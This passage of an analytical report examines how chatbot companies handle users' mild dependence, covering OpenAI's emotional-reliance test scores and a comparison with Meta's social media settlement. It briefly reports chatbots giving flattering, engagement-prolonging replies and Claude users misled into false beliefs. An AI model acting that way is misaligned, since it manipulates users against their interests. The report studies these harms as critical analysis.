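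| December 2025 | Anthropic | Detects suicide risk in chats and shows helplines | Unclear | Small | Yes |
| December 2025 | OpenAI | Begins estimating users' ages | Lawsuits over minors | Small | Test scores for under-18s from August 2026 |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Retires GPT-4o | Few remaining users, and lawsuits | Small | No |

Most of these changes address severe harms or protect teenagers. Google tests for manipulation that could do severe harm, so its test would not detect an office worker's habit of talking to a chatbot every night. Anthropic's sycophancy test is the clearest example of a company working on an everyday problem before any scandal.

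Companies apparently act on a harm only when it is visible as well as severe. In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence and, as the law requires, child exploitation material. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the investigators were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

The lawsuit by Adam Raine's parents may have sped up OpenAI's parental controls without causing them. OpenAI announced the controls a week after the parents sued, but its *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) says the work was already under way.

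### OpenAI's October 2025 update

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and other clinicians helped by writing ideal replies, rating real ones or advising on the approach. OpenAI reported the results later that month in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

| Measure | Psychosis and mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
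|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable replies in automated tests, August version of GPT-5 | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Acceptable replies in automated tests, October version | 92% | 91% | 97% |
| Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Estimated fall in unacceptable replies in real use since August | 65% | 65% | About 80% |

Emotional reliance is the mildest of these three harms, but it had the highest final test score and the largest estimated improvement in real use. OpenAI also added it to the standard tests for future models. If OpenAI cared only about deaths and breakdowns, it would have had little reason to reduce emotional reliance or to test future models for it.

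The automated tests probably make the gains look larger than they were. OpenAI built the tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly, which lowers the older model's score. A newer model would probably score higher even if it were no better overall.

In the automated test for emotional reliance, the share of unacceptable replies fell from 50% to 3%, a drop of 94%. Clinicians who judged 507 replies found a drop of only 42%, even though they were comparing the new model with GPT-4o, which OpenAI says was worse than GPT-5 at avoiding emotional reliance. The two methods used different conversations, so the figures need not match. The clinicians also disagreed with one another about roughly a quarter of the replies.

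OpenAI's published example of a good reply could still allow a user's habit of talking to AI to continue. In the example, a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. ChatGPT answers that it is there to add to what people offer, not replace them, and that the user deserves connection with others too. It then asks what makes talking to it feel easier. A therapist might well ask this, but the question also keeps the conversation going.

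### How the emotional-reliance test has gone since

OpenAI publishes a *system card* with each major model. The card describes the model's risks and its safety test results. Readers can use these cards to track emotional reliance from one model to the next.

| System card | Previous model | Score | New model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Instant, August version | 50.7% | GPT-5 Instant, October version | 97.6% |
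| November 2025 | GPT-5 Instant, October version | 98.6% | GPT-5.1 Instant | 94.5% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.1 Instant | 94.5% | GPT-5.2 Instant | 93.8% |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | 99.5% | GPT-5.5 Instant | 96.3% |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant, June version | 98.9% | GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.1% |

Only scores in the same row are comparable, because OpenAI keeps revising its tests. The August version of GPT-5 scored 50.7% in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), but 68.8% when the company scored it again about two weeks later. The 2026 rows use a different test, in which a simulated user holds a long and deliberately difficult conversation with the model. Its score is the share of the model's replies that follow OpenAI's policy, whereas the earlier test scored only the last reply.

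The score has fallen in every row since October 2025. OpenAI disclosed the first fall in its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), which describes GPT-5.1 Instant as more conversational than its predecessor. The share of unacceptable replies rose from 1.4% to 5.5% for emotional reliance, and from 5.6% to 11.7% for psychosis and related problems. Early A/B test measurements also suggested, with low statistical confidence, that emotional reliance had got worse. OpenAI released the model and said it would investigate.

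A month later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that GPT-5.2 Instant's unacceptable replies about psychosis and related problems had fallen to 0.5%, while those about emotional reliance had risen slightly, to 6.2%. As the claim about incentives predicts, the company reduced the severe problem but not the milder one.

Other results from the same period, however, showed improvement. The emotional-reliance score rose from 78.5% to 95.5% with GPT-5.2 Thinking, the version that reasons for longer before replying. When OpenAI later ran its simulated-user test on the two Instant models, GPT-5.2 scored 99.2% on emotional reliance, compared with 97.6% for GPT-5.1.

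The later drops are also weak evidence of neglect. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) says the May drop was not statistically significant, and a model update that month brought the score back to about 99%.

In August 2026, OpenAI's results got worse on self-harm, a severe harm. *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that Sol scored 90.1% on self-harm, down from 96.7% for the previous model, a statistically significant drop. OpenAI released Sol anyway because it had seen no increase in bad replies when it tried the model on real users. The company would probably have waited if fear of lawsuits over suicides governed every release.

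OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that Astra improved on Sol in emotional reliance, self-harm and other mental health problems.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. The software developer Simon Willison complained that the GPT-5.1 card gave "vanishingly little detail" about what the tests contain. The blogger Zvi, in *GPT 5.5*, saw no improvement in that model's mental health scores and noted that they measure only whether a reply breaks OpenAI's policy. A model could therefore get a perfect score even if the office worker talked to it every night.

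### Stricter rules for teenagers

Companies have done the most to reduce everyday dependence among children. OpenAI trains ChatGPT not to take part in romantic role-play with teenagers or present itself as a substitute for their real relationships. It applies a stricter standard for emotional reliance to under-18s than to adults. It also encourages teenagers to take breaks and can alert parents if their child seems to be planning self-harm.

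These rules work only if OpenAI knows who is under 18. In December 2025 it was starting to introduce a model that estimates users' ages and applies the protections automatically. Eight months later it published its first separate test scores for teenagers. Sol scored higher than the previous model in five of the six categories, including eating disorders and self-harm, but its score for emotional reliance fell from 93.7% to 92.1%. None of the six differences was statistically significant. Astra then scored higher in all six.

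Character.AI first limited users under 18 to two hours of open-ended chat a day, then ended such chats for them altogether. The ban covered every minor on the app, including those who were merely spending more time there than they wanted, but adults with the same habit could continue as before.

This division by age has more than one possible explanation. Most people accept that companies should restrict children's choices more than adults'. Lawsuits and regulators have also focused mainly on children, and adults are more likely to pay for chatbots.

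### Warmer personalities and erotic chat

OpenAI has also loosened restrictions. On 14 October 2025, less than two weeks after the safety update, Altman wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns, and that this had made it "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems" (post reproduced by HODL FM).

In his post, Altman divides users into those with mental health problems and those without, and treats the restrictions as a drawback for the second group. This leaves out mild dependence. The office worker, for example, has no mental health problem but might have found it easier to stop using a less enjoyable chatbot.

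OpenAI now lets customers choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". Choosing a drier one might weaken the office worker's habit, but the people most attached to a warm chatbot can keep it.

OpenAI also planned to allow erotic conversations for adults, reversing a decision it had made years earlier. In 2020 Replika was using OpenAI's technology, and Replika's users often had sexual conversations with their companions. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote online that they needed their companions to cope with depression or suicidal thoughts. Some OpenAI staff thought continuing to supply Replika was too risky, while others argued that adults should be free to do as they wished. The two companies parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content.

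In 2025, after announcing that it would offer erotic chat, OpenAI said it would ask a new council of outside experts how the feature might affect users' wellbeing. Because the announcement came first, the council could influence how OpenAI introduced the feature more easily than whether it did. But OpenAI has moved more slowly than it first suggested, and in August 2026 it was still using a filter to keep graphic erotic content from users.

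### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days of the outcry in August 2025. On 29 January 2026, it announced that it would permanently remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, the day before Valentine's Day.

Users who were attached to GPT-4o organised under the slogan "keep4o". They signed petitions, posted farewell messages and filled the live chat during a podcast interview with Altman. Some described losing the model as losing a partner or a friend. Others said it had helped them through illness or loneliness, or that it wrote better than its successors.

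OpenAI went ahead with retiring GPT-4o this time, even though it risked upsetting many users at once. The 0.1% of users who still chose the model each day would number about 800,000 if that percentage applied to the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had in late 2025.

The retirement of GPT-4o is consistent with the claim about incentives. OpenAI brought the model back when many customers wanted it and withdrew it when few did, and the model features in many of the lawsuits. But the company could also say that it had given people six months to adjust, and that maintaining an old and flattering model for so few users made little sense.

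Nobody has shown whether the people who lost access to GPT-4o are better off. Some may have spent more time with friends, and others may have moved to a companion app with fewer safeguards. OpenAI could have learned a lot about dependence by asking a sample of these users, with their consent, how they were doing three months later.

### When users say they feel addicted

Independent tests found that GPT-5 handled crises better than GPT-4o. Common Sense Media, a non-profit group that studies children's use of technology, and a team of Stanford psychiatrists compared the two models in October 2025. Nina Vasan, who directs the team's lab, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the particular condition. But it missed harmful patterns that emerged over a long conversation. OpenAI said it had made its safeguards more reliable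 in such conversations.

The MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI on the month-long trial also tested GPT-5. The model did significantly better than its predecessor in simulated mental health crises, but it still faltered when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

This result is directly relevant to mild dependence because someone who tells ChatGPT that they can't stop using it has identified the problem themselves, so OpenAI would not need to infer it from months of records. OpenAI could train the model to recognise such statements and help the user plan to cut back, just as it trains the model to recognise suicidal statements and suggest a helpline.

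The finding doesn't necessarily conflict with the 97% score for emotional reliance. The lab may have tested the August version of GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet trained on that problem. OpenAI's definition also centres on exclusive attachment to the chatbot, and a person can feel addicted to ChatGPT while seeing it only as a tool.

### What companies and researchers write about

A broader survey suggests that the whole field has paid little attention to everyday dependence. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched for keywords in the technical reports and system cards that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek published between 2022 and 2025. Hate speech and discrimination appeared from the start, and weapons and cyberattacks received more attention in the last two years. Addiction and the loss of skills featured far less.

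They then searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, more than 2,000 concerned AI safety, but only ten concerned harm to users' thinking or mental health. Two of the papers they found dealt with addiction, and none with the loss of skills.

They suggest five reasons:

- Companies must obey the law, and existing rules cover harms such as discrimination and illegal content.
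- Companies make money by offering products that people trust and feel comfortable using, so they work on errors and offensive replies.
- Some harms are easy to identify in a piece of text, whereas dependence is hard to recognise in its early stages.
- Researchers prefer problems on which they can make quick progress.
- University researchers tend to follow the industry's priorities, because companies have the money, the computing power and much of the talent.

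The researchers acknowledge that these reasons rest largely on their own judgement, and the survey does not test one against another. The second is closest to the claim about incentives, but the third and fourth would apply even to a developer that earned nothing from its users. The last can explain gaps in academic research but not a company's own decisions.

Keyword counts are also a crude measure of effort. A report that mentions "addiction" once counts as considering it, even if the company did nothing. A paper on sycophancy may be relevant to dependence without using any of the keywords. Many studies of how people relate to chatbots appear at conferences on human–computer interaction, which the survey left out. Most of the company documents it covers predate OpenAI's emotional-reliance test. Still, ten papers out of 18,000 is so few that better keywords would probably not change the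 overall conclusion.

### How the rival explanations fare

OpenAI's work on emotional reliance supports the view that the problem had been hard to measure. Once the company had defined it and built a test, it quickly improved the model's score, and it has kept testing since. But difficulty of measurement cannot explain why GPT-5 responded poorly to users who openly said they felt addicted. OpenAI had also measured dependence with questionnaires in its trial with MIT, a year before it trained a model to respond to signs of dependence.

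A company that prioritized severe harms would turn to milder ones as it brought the severe ones under control. OpenAI partly did this by working on emotional reliance alongside suicide and psychosis. But when Altman announced that the company had mitigated the serious problems, he said it would next relax the restrictions.

Respect for adult choice fits the record best in some ways, since it explains the strict rules for teenagers, the choice of personalities and the plan for erotic chat. A company that respected adult choice would also help adults who want to use its product less. OpenAI's parental controls already let parents set hours when a teenager can't use ChatGPT, so the company has built most of what the office worker would need to set such hours for themselves.

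OpenAI has trained its models against emotional reliance, which it would have had no reason to do if everyday dependence were just ordinary usefulness. But its test covers only the more intense cases, so the company may still see a nightly habit like the office worker's as a sign of a good product.

The research that companies publish about themselves is the hardest evidence to reconcile with the claim about incentives. OpenAI reported that its heaviest users were lonelier, and Anthropic reported that people tend to approve of conversations that might mislead them. These findings don't help sell chatbots and could help people who sue the companies. OpenAI also continues to publish emotional-reliance scores even when they fall.

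However, publishing a finding costs a company much less than acting on it. Companies have changed what their chatbots say to people who are visibly attached to them, and have restricted teenagers' use. But they have published almost no evidence that any of these changes helped adults who wanted to use a chatbot less.

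## What happened when social media companies faced the same choice

Many people use social media more than they would like, and researchers have measured this overuse more carefully than overuse of chatbots. In 2026, American juries and state governments began to make social media companies pay for products that they said had hooked children.

### How much use people would rather avoid

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults recruited through adverts on Facebook and Instagram. Participants installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers call all of this social media use, although people also use browsers for other things.

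Economists call a habit an addiction if using the product today makes people want it more tomorrow, and if people use it more than they would have chosen in advance. The experiment tested these two conditions separately.

To test the first, the researchers paid a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. The group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Using the apps less weakened the habit, as the group still used them for 19 minutes a day less than the others in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that.

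The group learned about the bonus three weeks before it began. If they had planned ahead as Becker and Murphy's model of rational addiction assumes people do, they would have started cutting back immediately, because a weaker habit would make the bonus easier to earn. They cut back early by only about 12% of what the researchers' model predicts for people who plan this way, and possibly not at all. Yet they understood the habit well enough to predict correctly that they would use the apps less after the bonus ended.

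To test self-control, the researchers let a random group set a daily time limit for each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and most people could not immediately override it. Without being paid to, 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them into the final weeks. Use in this group fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks, which someone content with their own use would have little reason to do.

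The researchers then used a mathematical model to estimate that, without self-control problems, people would use the apps 48 minutes less a day in the long run, a fall of 31%. This is larger than the direct effect of 22 minutes because of habit. Someone who uses an app less this week will want it less next week.

A simplified calculation shows how 22 minutes can grow to 48. Suppose that each minute saved leads to a further saving of 0.54 minutes later, which leads to another saving 0.54 times as large, and so on:

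22 + 22 × 0.54 + 22 × 0.54² + … = 22 ÷ (1 − 0.54) ≈ 48

Unlike the 22 minutes, the 31% therefore depends on the assumptions that demand for the apps follows a straight line, that a habit fades by a constant share in each period, and that the limits removed self-control problems completely. The last assumption is cautious, because if people still overused the apps despite their limits, the true problem is larger.

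The experiment may exaggerate the effect of offering limits. Allcott and colleagues used surveys to guide participants through setting limits that matched the amount of use they considered ideal, and they expect that a limit tool without this help would have had a smaller effect. Participants had also volunteered for a study of phone use, and the study took place during a pandemic. But when the researchers adjusted the sample to look more like the American population, the estimated effect of self-control problems grew.

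### Who overuses, and what it costs them

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate in *Digital addiction*, a Brookings policy brief, that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants, more than 60 minutes for 32%, and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

By these figures, the 13% contribute at least 13 minutes to the average of 48, and the other 19% who overuse the apps by more than an hour contribute at least 11. Together, these two groups make up about a third of users and account for at least half of the unwanted minutes. Overuse is more concentrated than gambling harm was in the Victorian study, but it still extends well beyond a small group of addicts.

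Allcott and colleagues estimate that overusing social media costs each person only $4.62 over three weeks, or about $80 a year. Across 254 million American users, that comes to $20.3 billion a year. They also cite estimates that a single platform gives Americans benefits worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year. People can therefore overuse a product and still be much better off for having it.

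Reducing use also had only a small benefit. The people paid to cut back scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on overall wellbeing, mainly because they could concentrate better. Their happiness, depression and anxiety did not change significantly. The office worker's chatbot habit might do similarly modest harm.

### What Facebook's own research found

Facebook's researchers had studied overuse before this experiment. For *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use* (2019), Justin Cheng, Moira Burke and Elena Goetz Davis surveyed 20,000 users and compared their answers with records of their activity on the site. They counted use as problematic only if people reported both a serious effect on their lives and a lack of control. By that definition, they estimated that at most 3.1% of American users had a problem. Compared with other users, these people spent more time on Facebook,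 particularly at night, but also rated it as more valuable to them.

The Wall Street Journal reported a much higher figure from internal documents in November 2021. About one in eight users had told the company that their compulsive use affected their sleep, work, parenting or relationships, which would be about 360 million people. The two figures differ fourfold, probably because the surveys asked different questions and set different thresholds. The same difficulty affects OpenAI's weekly estimates.

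A Facebook team that worked on users' wellbeing proposed several remedies. According to the Journal, the company adopted some, including optional features that encouraged breaks and reduced notifications, and shut the team down in late 2019. Like voluntary deposit limits for gamblers, optional tools mostly help people who look for them, but in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, the surveys brought the limits to everyone's attention.

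Plaintiffs later used research by Meta, Facebook's parent company, against it. Court filings that Reuters reported in November 2025 describe a 2020 study, called Project Mercury internally, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project without publishing the result and says the method was flawed. People who know they are in such a study may indeed report what they think the researchers expect. But an independent study that Allcott and colleagues cite also found a small improvement in wellbeing when people left Facebook for four weeks.

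EPIC, a privacy group, reports that the states' case against Meta also relied heavily on the company's internal research and communications. If a chatbot company studied mild dependence, plaintiffs could use its findings in the same way.

Another of Meta's experiments suggests that restraint may hurt business less than managers fear. *Notifications: Why Less Is More* (2022), by Meta's analysts, describes sending some Facebook users far fewer notifications. These users visited less at first, but over about a year their visits recovered and then exceeded those of users who received the usual number. A company that judged the change after a few weeks would have rejected it. The result is less encouraging for users who wanted to cut back, because the change eventually led people to visit more often.

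### Verdicts in Los Angeles and New Mexico

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had designed their platforms negligently and awarded $6 million in damages, Allcott and colleagues report. The plaintiff, known in court as K.G.M., was a young woman who said that compulsive use since childhood had damaged her mental health. Hers was the first social media addiction case to reach trial, and thousands of others were pending. Six million dollars is a trivial sum for either company, but 2,000 such awards would cost $12 billion.

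New Mexico won a larger sum by suing on behalf of the public. A jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating the state's consumer-protection laws, News From The States reported. In August, the state court also ordered Meta to pay for a $567 million fund to reduce harm to young people. That order was based on *public nuisance*, a legal claim that lets a government make a company repair damage to the whole community. Neither claim requires the state to show how much each teenager lost. But New Mexico had sued largely over the sexual exploitation of children on Meta's platforms, so its victory is weaker evidence about overuse than the Los Angeles verdict.

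The largest case came to trial in Oakland, California, on 18 August. The states accused Meta of designing features that encouraged excessive use, misleading the public about the risks, and collecting data from children under 13. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports that Meta said in a court filing the penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, though legal experts thought a sum of that size unlikely, if not impossible. Consumer-protection laws often set a penalty for each violation, so a practice that affects millions of people can become extremely expensive even if no single victim has lost much.

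In the second week, Meta settled.

### What Meta agreed to do

The main agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and is worth up to $17.1 billion over ten years. Texas made its own deal for more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Even if it pays the full $17.1 billion, the average annual cost will be less than 1% of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

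About $12 billion of the money is guaranteed. The remaining $5.3 billion or so depends on what Meta's competitors do.

The agreement also changes Facebook and Instagram for users under 18. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) lists the new settings:

| Feature | Setting for under-18s |
|---|---|
| Daily use | Two hours across both apps, unless a parent lifts the limit |
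| Night | No viewing of feeds or posting between midnight and 6 a.m. by default |
| School hours | Most notifications muted from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. |
| Pause prompts | After every 15 minutes of continuous use, and at 60 and 90 minutes in a day |
| Likes | Hidden by default |
| Personalised feed | On, unless the teenager or a parent chooses otherwise |
| Autoplay | On, unless the teenager or a parent chooses otherwise |

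Direct messages are exempt from the daily, night-time and school-hours restrictions. Most of the terms last ten years.

The states told the court about serious harm to children's mental health, but the limits they obtained also apply to ordinary overuse. A teenager who scrolls for 20 minutes at a time will see a pause prompt even if nothing is wrong, and one who stays up too late will lose the feed at midnight. This is evidence that lawsuits can address more than the worst cases.

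The two-hour limit will affect fewer people than the prompts, much as a £5 cap on online slot games affects only those who stake more than that. A teenager who wants to use the apps less could still spend nearly two hours a day on them. The features that make people want to keep watching are still on by default, and the agreement doesn't address infinite scroll, which keeps loading new posts as the user scrolls.

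An independent auditor will check whether Meta complies, with access to the company's staff, systems and data. The auditor reports to a committee of state attorneys general. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding, according to Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*.

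The timing of the company's changes fits the claim about incentives. Facebook had evidence of widespread overuse by 2019 and responded mainly with optional tools. It accepted automatic limits only after the states had brought it to trial. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company consistently put profit ahead of safety and focused on how often and for how long people used its products. He said Meta earns nothing from people who "step away from the product". But Meta did not wait for a court to force every change. It introduced special accounts for teenagers in 2024, after bad publicity and lawsuits but before any verdict.

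### Why Meta wants its rivals to follow

Meta says that teenagers restricted on one app "simply move to another". If that is right, a company that limits use when its competitors don't loses users without helping them much.

Suppose a teenager spends 90 minutes a day on Instagram and 90 on TikTok. Instagram introduces a one-hour limit, and 20 of the 30 lost minutes go to TikTok. The teenager's total use falls by only 10 minutes. If both apps limit use to an hour, the total falls by 60 minutes. Instagram loses 30 minutes either way, but if it acts alone, TikTok gains more time to show adverts and may eventually take the teenager's friends too.

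The settlement tries to solve this problem by requiring Meta to block access for more of the night and reduce the daily limit if TikTok, YouTube and Snap all become bound by equivalent obligations. These competitors can meet this condition by settling with the states, coming under a law with the same effect, or complying voluntarily in a way that outsiders can verify.

Meta says it will release the last $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok adopt a one-hour daily limit, a night-time block and age checks, and make matching payments. This gives the states a financial reason to pursue both companies.

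Meta has therefore promised to pay more if its competitors are restrained. It may think equal restrictions are worth $5.3 billion, or it may doubt that it will ever have to pay. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the agreement the day it was announced, but questioned whether the conditions would be met, because the other companies were not parties to the case. The states and Meta replied that several states were already suing those companies or considering laws that could impose similar duties, according to the Daily Journal.

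A new competitor could undo the arrangement, because the condition may lapse if a similar app gains at least 5 million teenage users who spend 30 minutes a day on it for four months in a row. A chatbot would probably not count, because the app has to work much like Instagram or TikTok. A teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram could still talk to a companion app all night.

Daphne Keller, a specialist in internet law, could find no precedent for a company paying state officials to impose rules on its competitors. *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (Keller, 2026) also examines TikTok's later settlement with Alabama, reached on 25 September, shortly before a trial. TikTok accepted restrictions similar to Meta's, some of them worded identically. Alabama receives $116.2 million immediately and another $183.8 million if enough other states settle with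 TikTok. Alabama therefore profits when other states settle, whether or not the terms are good for those states' teenagers.

TikTok's decision still suggests that the competitive problem can be solved, because one large company's settlement made it easier for the next to agree to similar limits. But limits in one state fall far short of a national rule, and YouTube and Snap would have to accept them too.

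### Too weak or too intrusive

Critics who think the settlement is too weak mostly object that it leaves the product's basic design unchanged. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law told Bansal and Hendrix that it relies too much on parents and not enough on changing the algorithms that keep children from leaving. The judge similarly worried about teenagers whose parents can't or won't supervise their accounts, and about ways around the controls.

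Béjar wanted Meta to have to show that young people had come to less harm, as measured by someone else. A company can install every pause prompt the agreement requires without knowing whether anyone stops scrolling. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, added that the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. JURIST reports that the public will get summaries, but these may not contain the data that parents or researchers would need.

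Florida refused to join the settlement. Its attorney general called the deal inadequate and said the state would continue toward trial, according to the Expert Institute, a firm that supplies expert witnesses. Thousands of claims by individuals and school districts also continue because the settlement doesn't cover them.

Other critics think the deal is too intrusive. Meta has a year to show that it can distinguish children under 13, teenagers and adults with the required accuracy. To find teenagers who claim to be older, it has to estimate everyone's age, and adults it misclassifies may have to prove theirs. AEI's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* lists the threat to privacy and anonymity among the main criticisms.

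Some lawyers also object that the states used a settlement to obtain terms that the First Amendment would have stopped them from imposing by law. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) reports this view alongside support from Common Sense Media, whose lawyer called the deal imperfect but welcomed its time limits and safe default settings. The objection matters for competition because, if a court struck down a law with the same terms, the states could bind Meta's competitors only by suing or persuading each of them, and a company that refused to settle could keep the users that the others gave up.

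### How far the comparison with chatbots holds

The new limits protect people under 18, while the best evidence of overuse comes from adults. Participants in the *Digital Addiction* experiment were 34 years old on average, and Allcott and colleagues say their data don't provide direct evidence about children. Adults who wanted to use Instagram less got nothing from the settlement except more publicity for the problem. OpenAI and Character.AI also treat users under 18 differently from adults, so the office worker would probably gain little if chatbot companies signed a similar agreement.

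Meta also has more to lose from a time limit than most chatbot companies do. Each extra minute on Instagram gives Meta a chance to show another advert and costs little to provide, whereas long chats cost OpenAI money and earn it little. OpenAI could therefore accept a two-hour limit more easily than Meta did, but it would not find it easier to accept a change that made people return on fewer days.

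Social networks are also harder to leave than chatbots. Someone who leaves Instagram may lose touch with friends who stay, and Allcott and colleagues describe research suggesting that some people use a platform mainly because everyone else does, and would prefer that it didn't exist. Leaving ChatGPT doesn't cut people off from their friends, so they can more easily switch to a less habit-forming chatbot. But this also makes restraint riskier for the company, because a user annoyed by a pause prompt can open Gemini seconds later. The exception is a companion chatbot that someone has grown attached to, as Replika's users had, because no competitor can replace it.

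Chatbot companies also have more control over what people see than social media companies do. Instagram mostly shows posts by its users, and American law largely shields platforms from liability for what users post, which is partly why the lawsuits focused on design features such as notifications and feeds. A chatbot company's own model writes every reply, so the company can't blame another user for a flattering remark or a plea to stay, and it can change how the model talks to everyone in a single update. It is also less likely to have the same legal protection.

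Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement is a warning to AI developers that they won't have five to seven years to work out how to treat children and teenagers. Facebook's researchers published their estimate of problematic use in 2019, and Meta agreed to binding limits for teenagers seven years later.

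## Measures that would detect mild dependence

Facebook surveyed its users to find out how many felt their use was out of control. Chatbot companies mostly publish counts of people in crisis and judge new versions partly by whether users like them. Neither measure would detect a mildly dependent user who enjoys each conversation but wishes there were fewer.

Average satisfaction can also rise while some people become worse off. Suppose an update raises satisfaction by 0.2 points on a five-point scale for 90% of users and lowers it by one point for the other 10%. The average rises by 0.08 points, so the company sees an improvement. The survey also excludes anyone who was unhappy enough to leave.

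### What young adults say about their own dependence

Companies could give users one of the existing questionnaires on AI dependence, but these may miss people who are mildly dependent. *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, an August 2026 paper by researchers from Microsoft and two universities, surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. Of these, 74 agreed that they were dependent, but on average they disagreed with the statements on the existing questionnaires. At least half of the 74 gave the lowest possible score to the statement that they could not bear to lose access.

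Several of these scales measure absorption or emotional need, but only five of the 74 participants used chatbots for companionship. Participants instead described turning to the chatbot first for almost everything, using it to save effort, and leaving their learning and decisions to it. One programmer had noticed their coding skills fading as they reviewed the chatbot's code instead of writing their own.

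The 74 typically used chatbots several times a day, compared with several times a week for the others, and their use had "increased a lot" rather than "a little". The groups did not differ notably in session length, but the researchers disregarded any difference smaller than 0.7 standard deviations, so session length may still matter somewhat.

Frequency of use is also an imperfect substitute for asking people what they want. Someone may call themselves dependent only because they open ChatGPT ten times a day, and be happy with how often they use it. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) includes a questionnaire item about opening a chatbot without meaning to, which comes closer to measuring mild dependence.

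### Unwanted use and later regret

A more direct measure is the gap between actual and desired use. A company could ask a random sample of users how many days last week they would have liked to use the chatbot, then compare their answers with its usage records. The *Digital Addiction* experiment similarly helped people set limits that matched their ideal use.

The company should measure use from its own records because people tend to underestimate it. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people expected to use AI for simple tasks less often than another group actually did. In *LLMs as Oracles*, 52 people donated their chat histories, about 140,000 messages in all. They underestimated how often they had asked AI to make personal judgements and decisions for them. After seeing the figures, many were surprised and said they intended to do it less.

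A company that wanted to report a small gap between how much people use its chatbot and how much they want to use it could ask what they want before showing them their actual use. It could also ask just after the chatbot had solved a difficult problem. Publishing only the average gap would also hide how many users want to use the chatbot less. If 30% want one day less, 30% want one day more, and the rest want no change, the average gap is zero.

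A company could also measure regret by reminding users of a conversation three days later and asking whether it had been a good use of their time. The delay matters because someone who enjoys a conversation at 11 p.m. doesn't yet know how tired they will be the next day. Asking some of these users the same question about an evening of television would provide a baseline, since people also regret other ways they spend their evenings.

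A company could most easily game this measure by choosing which conversations to ask about. The office worker may have 40 useful exchanges about work each week and seven unwanted ones at night, so a survey that samples all conversations equally will mostly find satisfaction. The company could also delay the survey until people have forgotten the evening. An outside body could prevent both by fixing the delay and the sampling method in advance. Measuring regret would still miss people who don't realise that a chatbot has misled them, such as the Claude users who acted on false beliefs and kept approving of the conversations.

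### Comparing users over months

Surveys about regret can't show whether a chatbot has made someone lonelier or worse at writing. To measure those effects, a company needs a *holdout*, a random group that does not receive a change when everyone else does. The company can then compare the two groups' wellbeing, time with friends and ability to do a task without help.

Companies already run the kind of experiments needed to detect mild dependence, but they tend to measure other things. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes A/B tests of a chatbot in public use. The main measures of success are "engagement breadth", based on how many days people use the chatbot, and "engagement depth", based on how much active users do. A company could also survey the same randomly assigned groups about their lives.

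The closest published model for such a trial had participants give up chatbots altogether. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. They paid a random half to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI service addresses and checked for lapses on ChatGPT.

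The people who stopped using AI for two weeks became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the others and saw more people in person. Some asked relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. Their general wellbeing and working hours did not change significantly. Two weeks after the trial, they were still less lonely and felt more competent, but nobody tested their actual competence.

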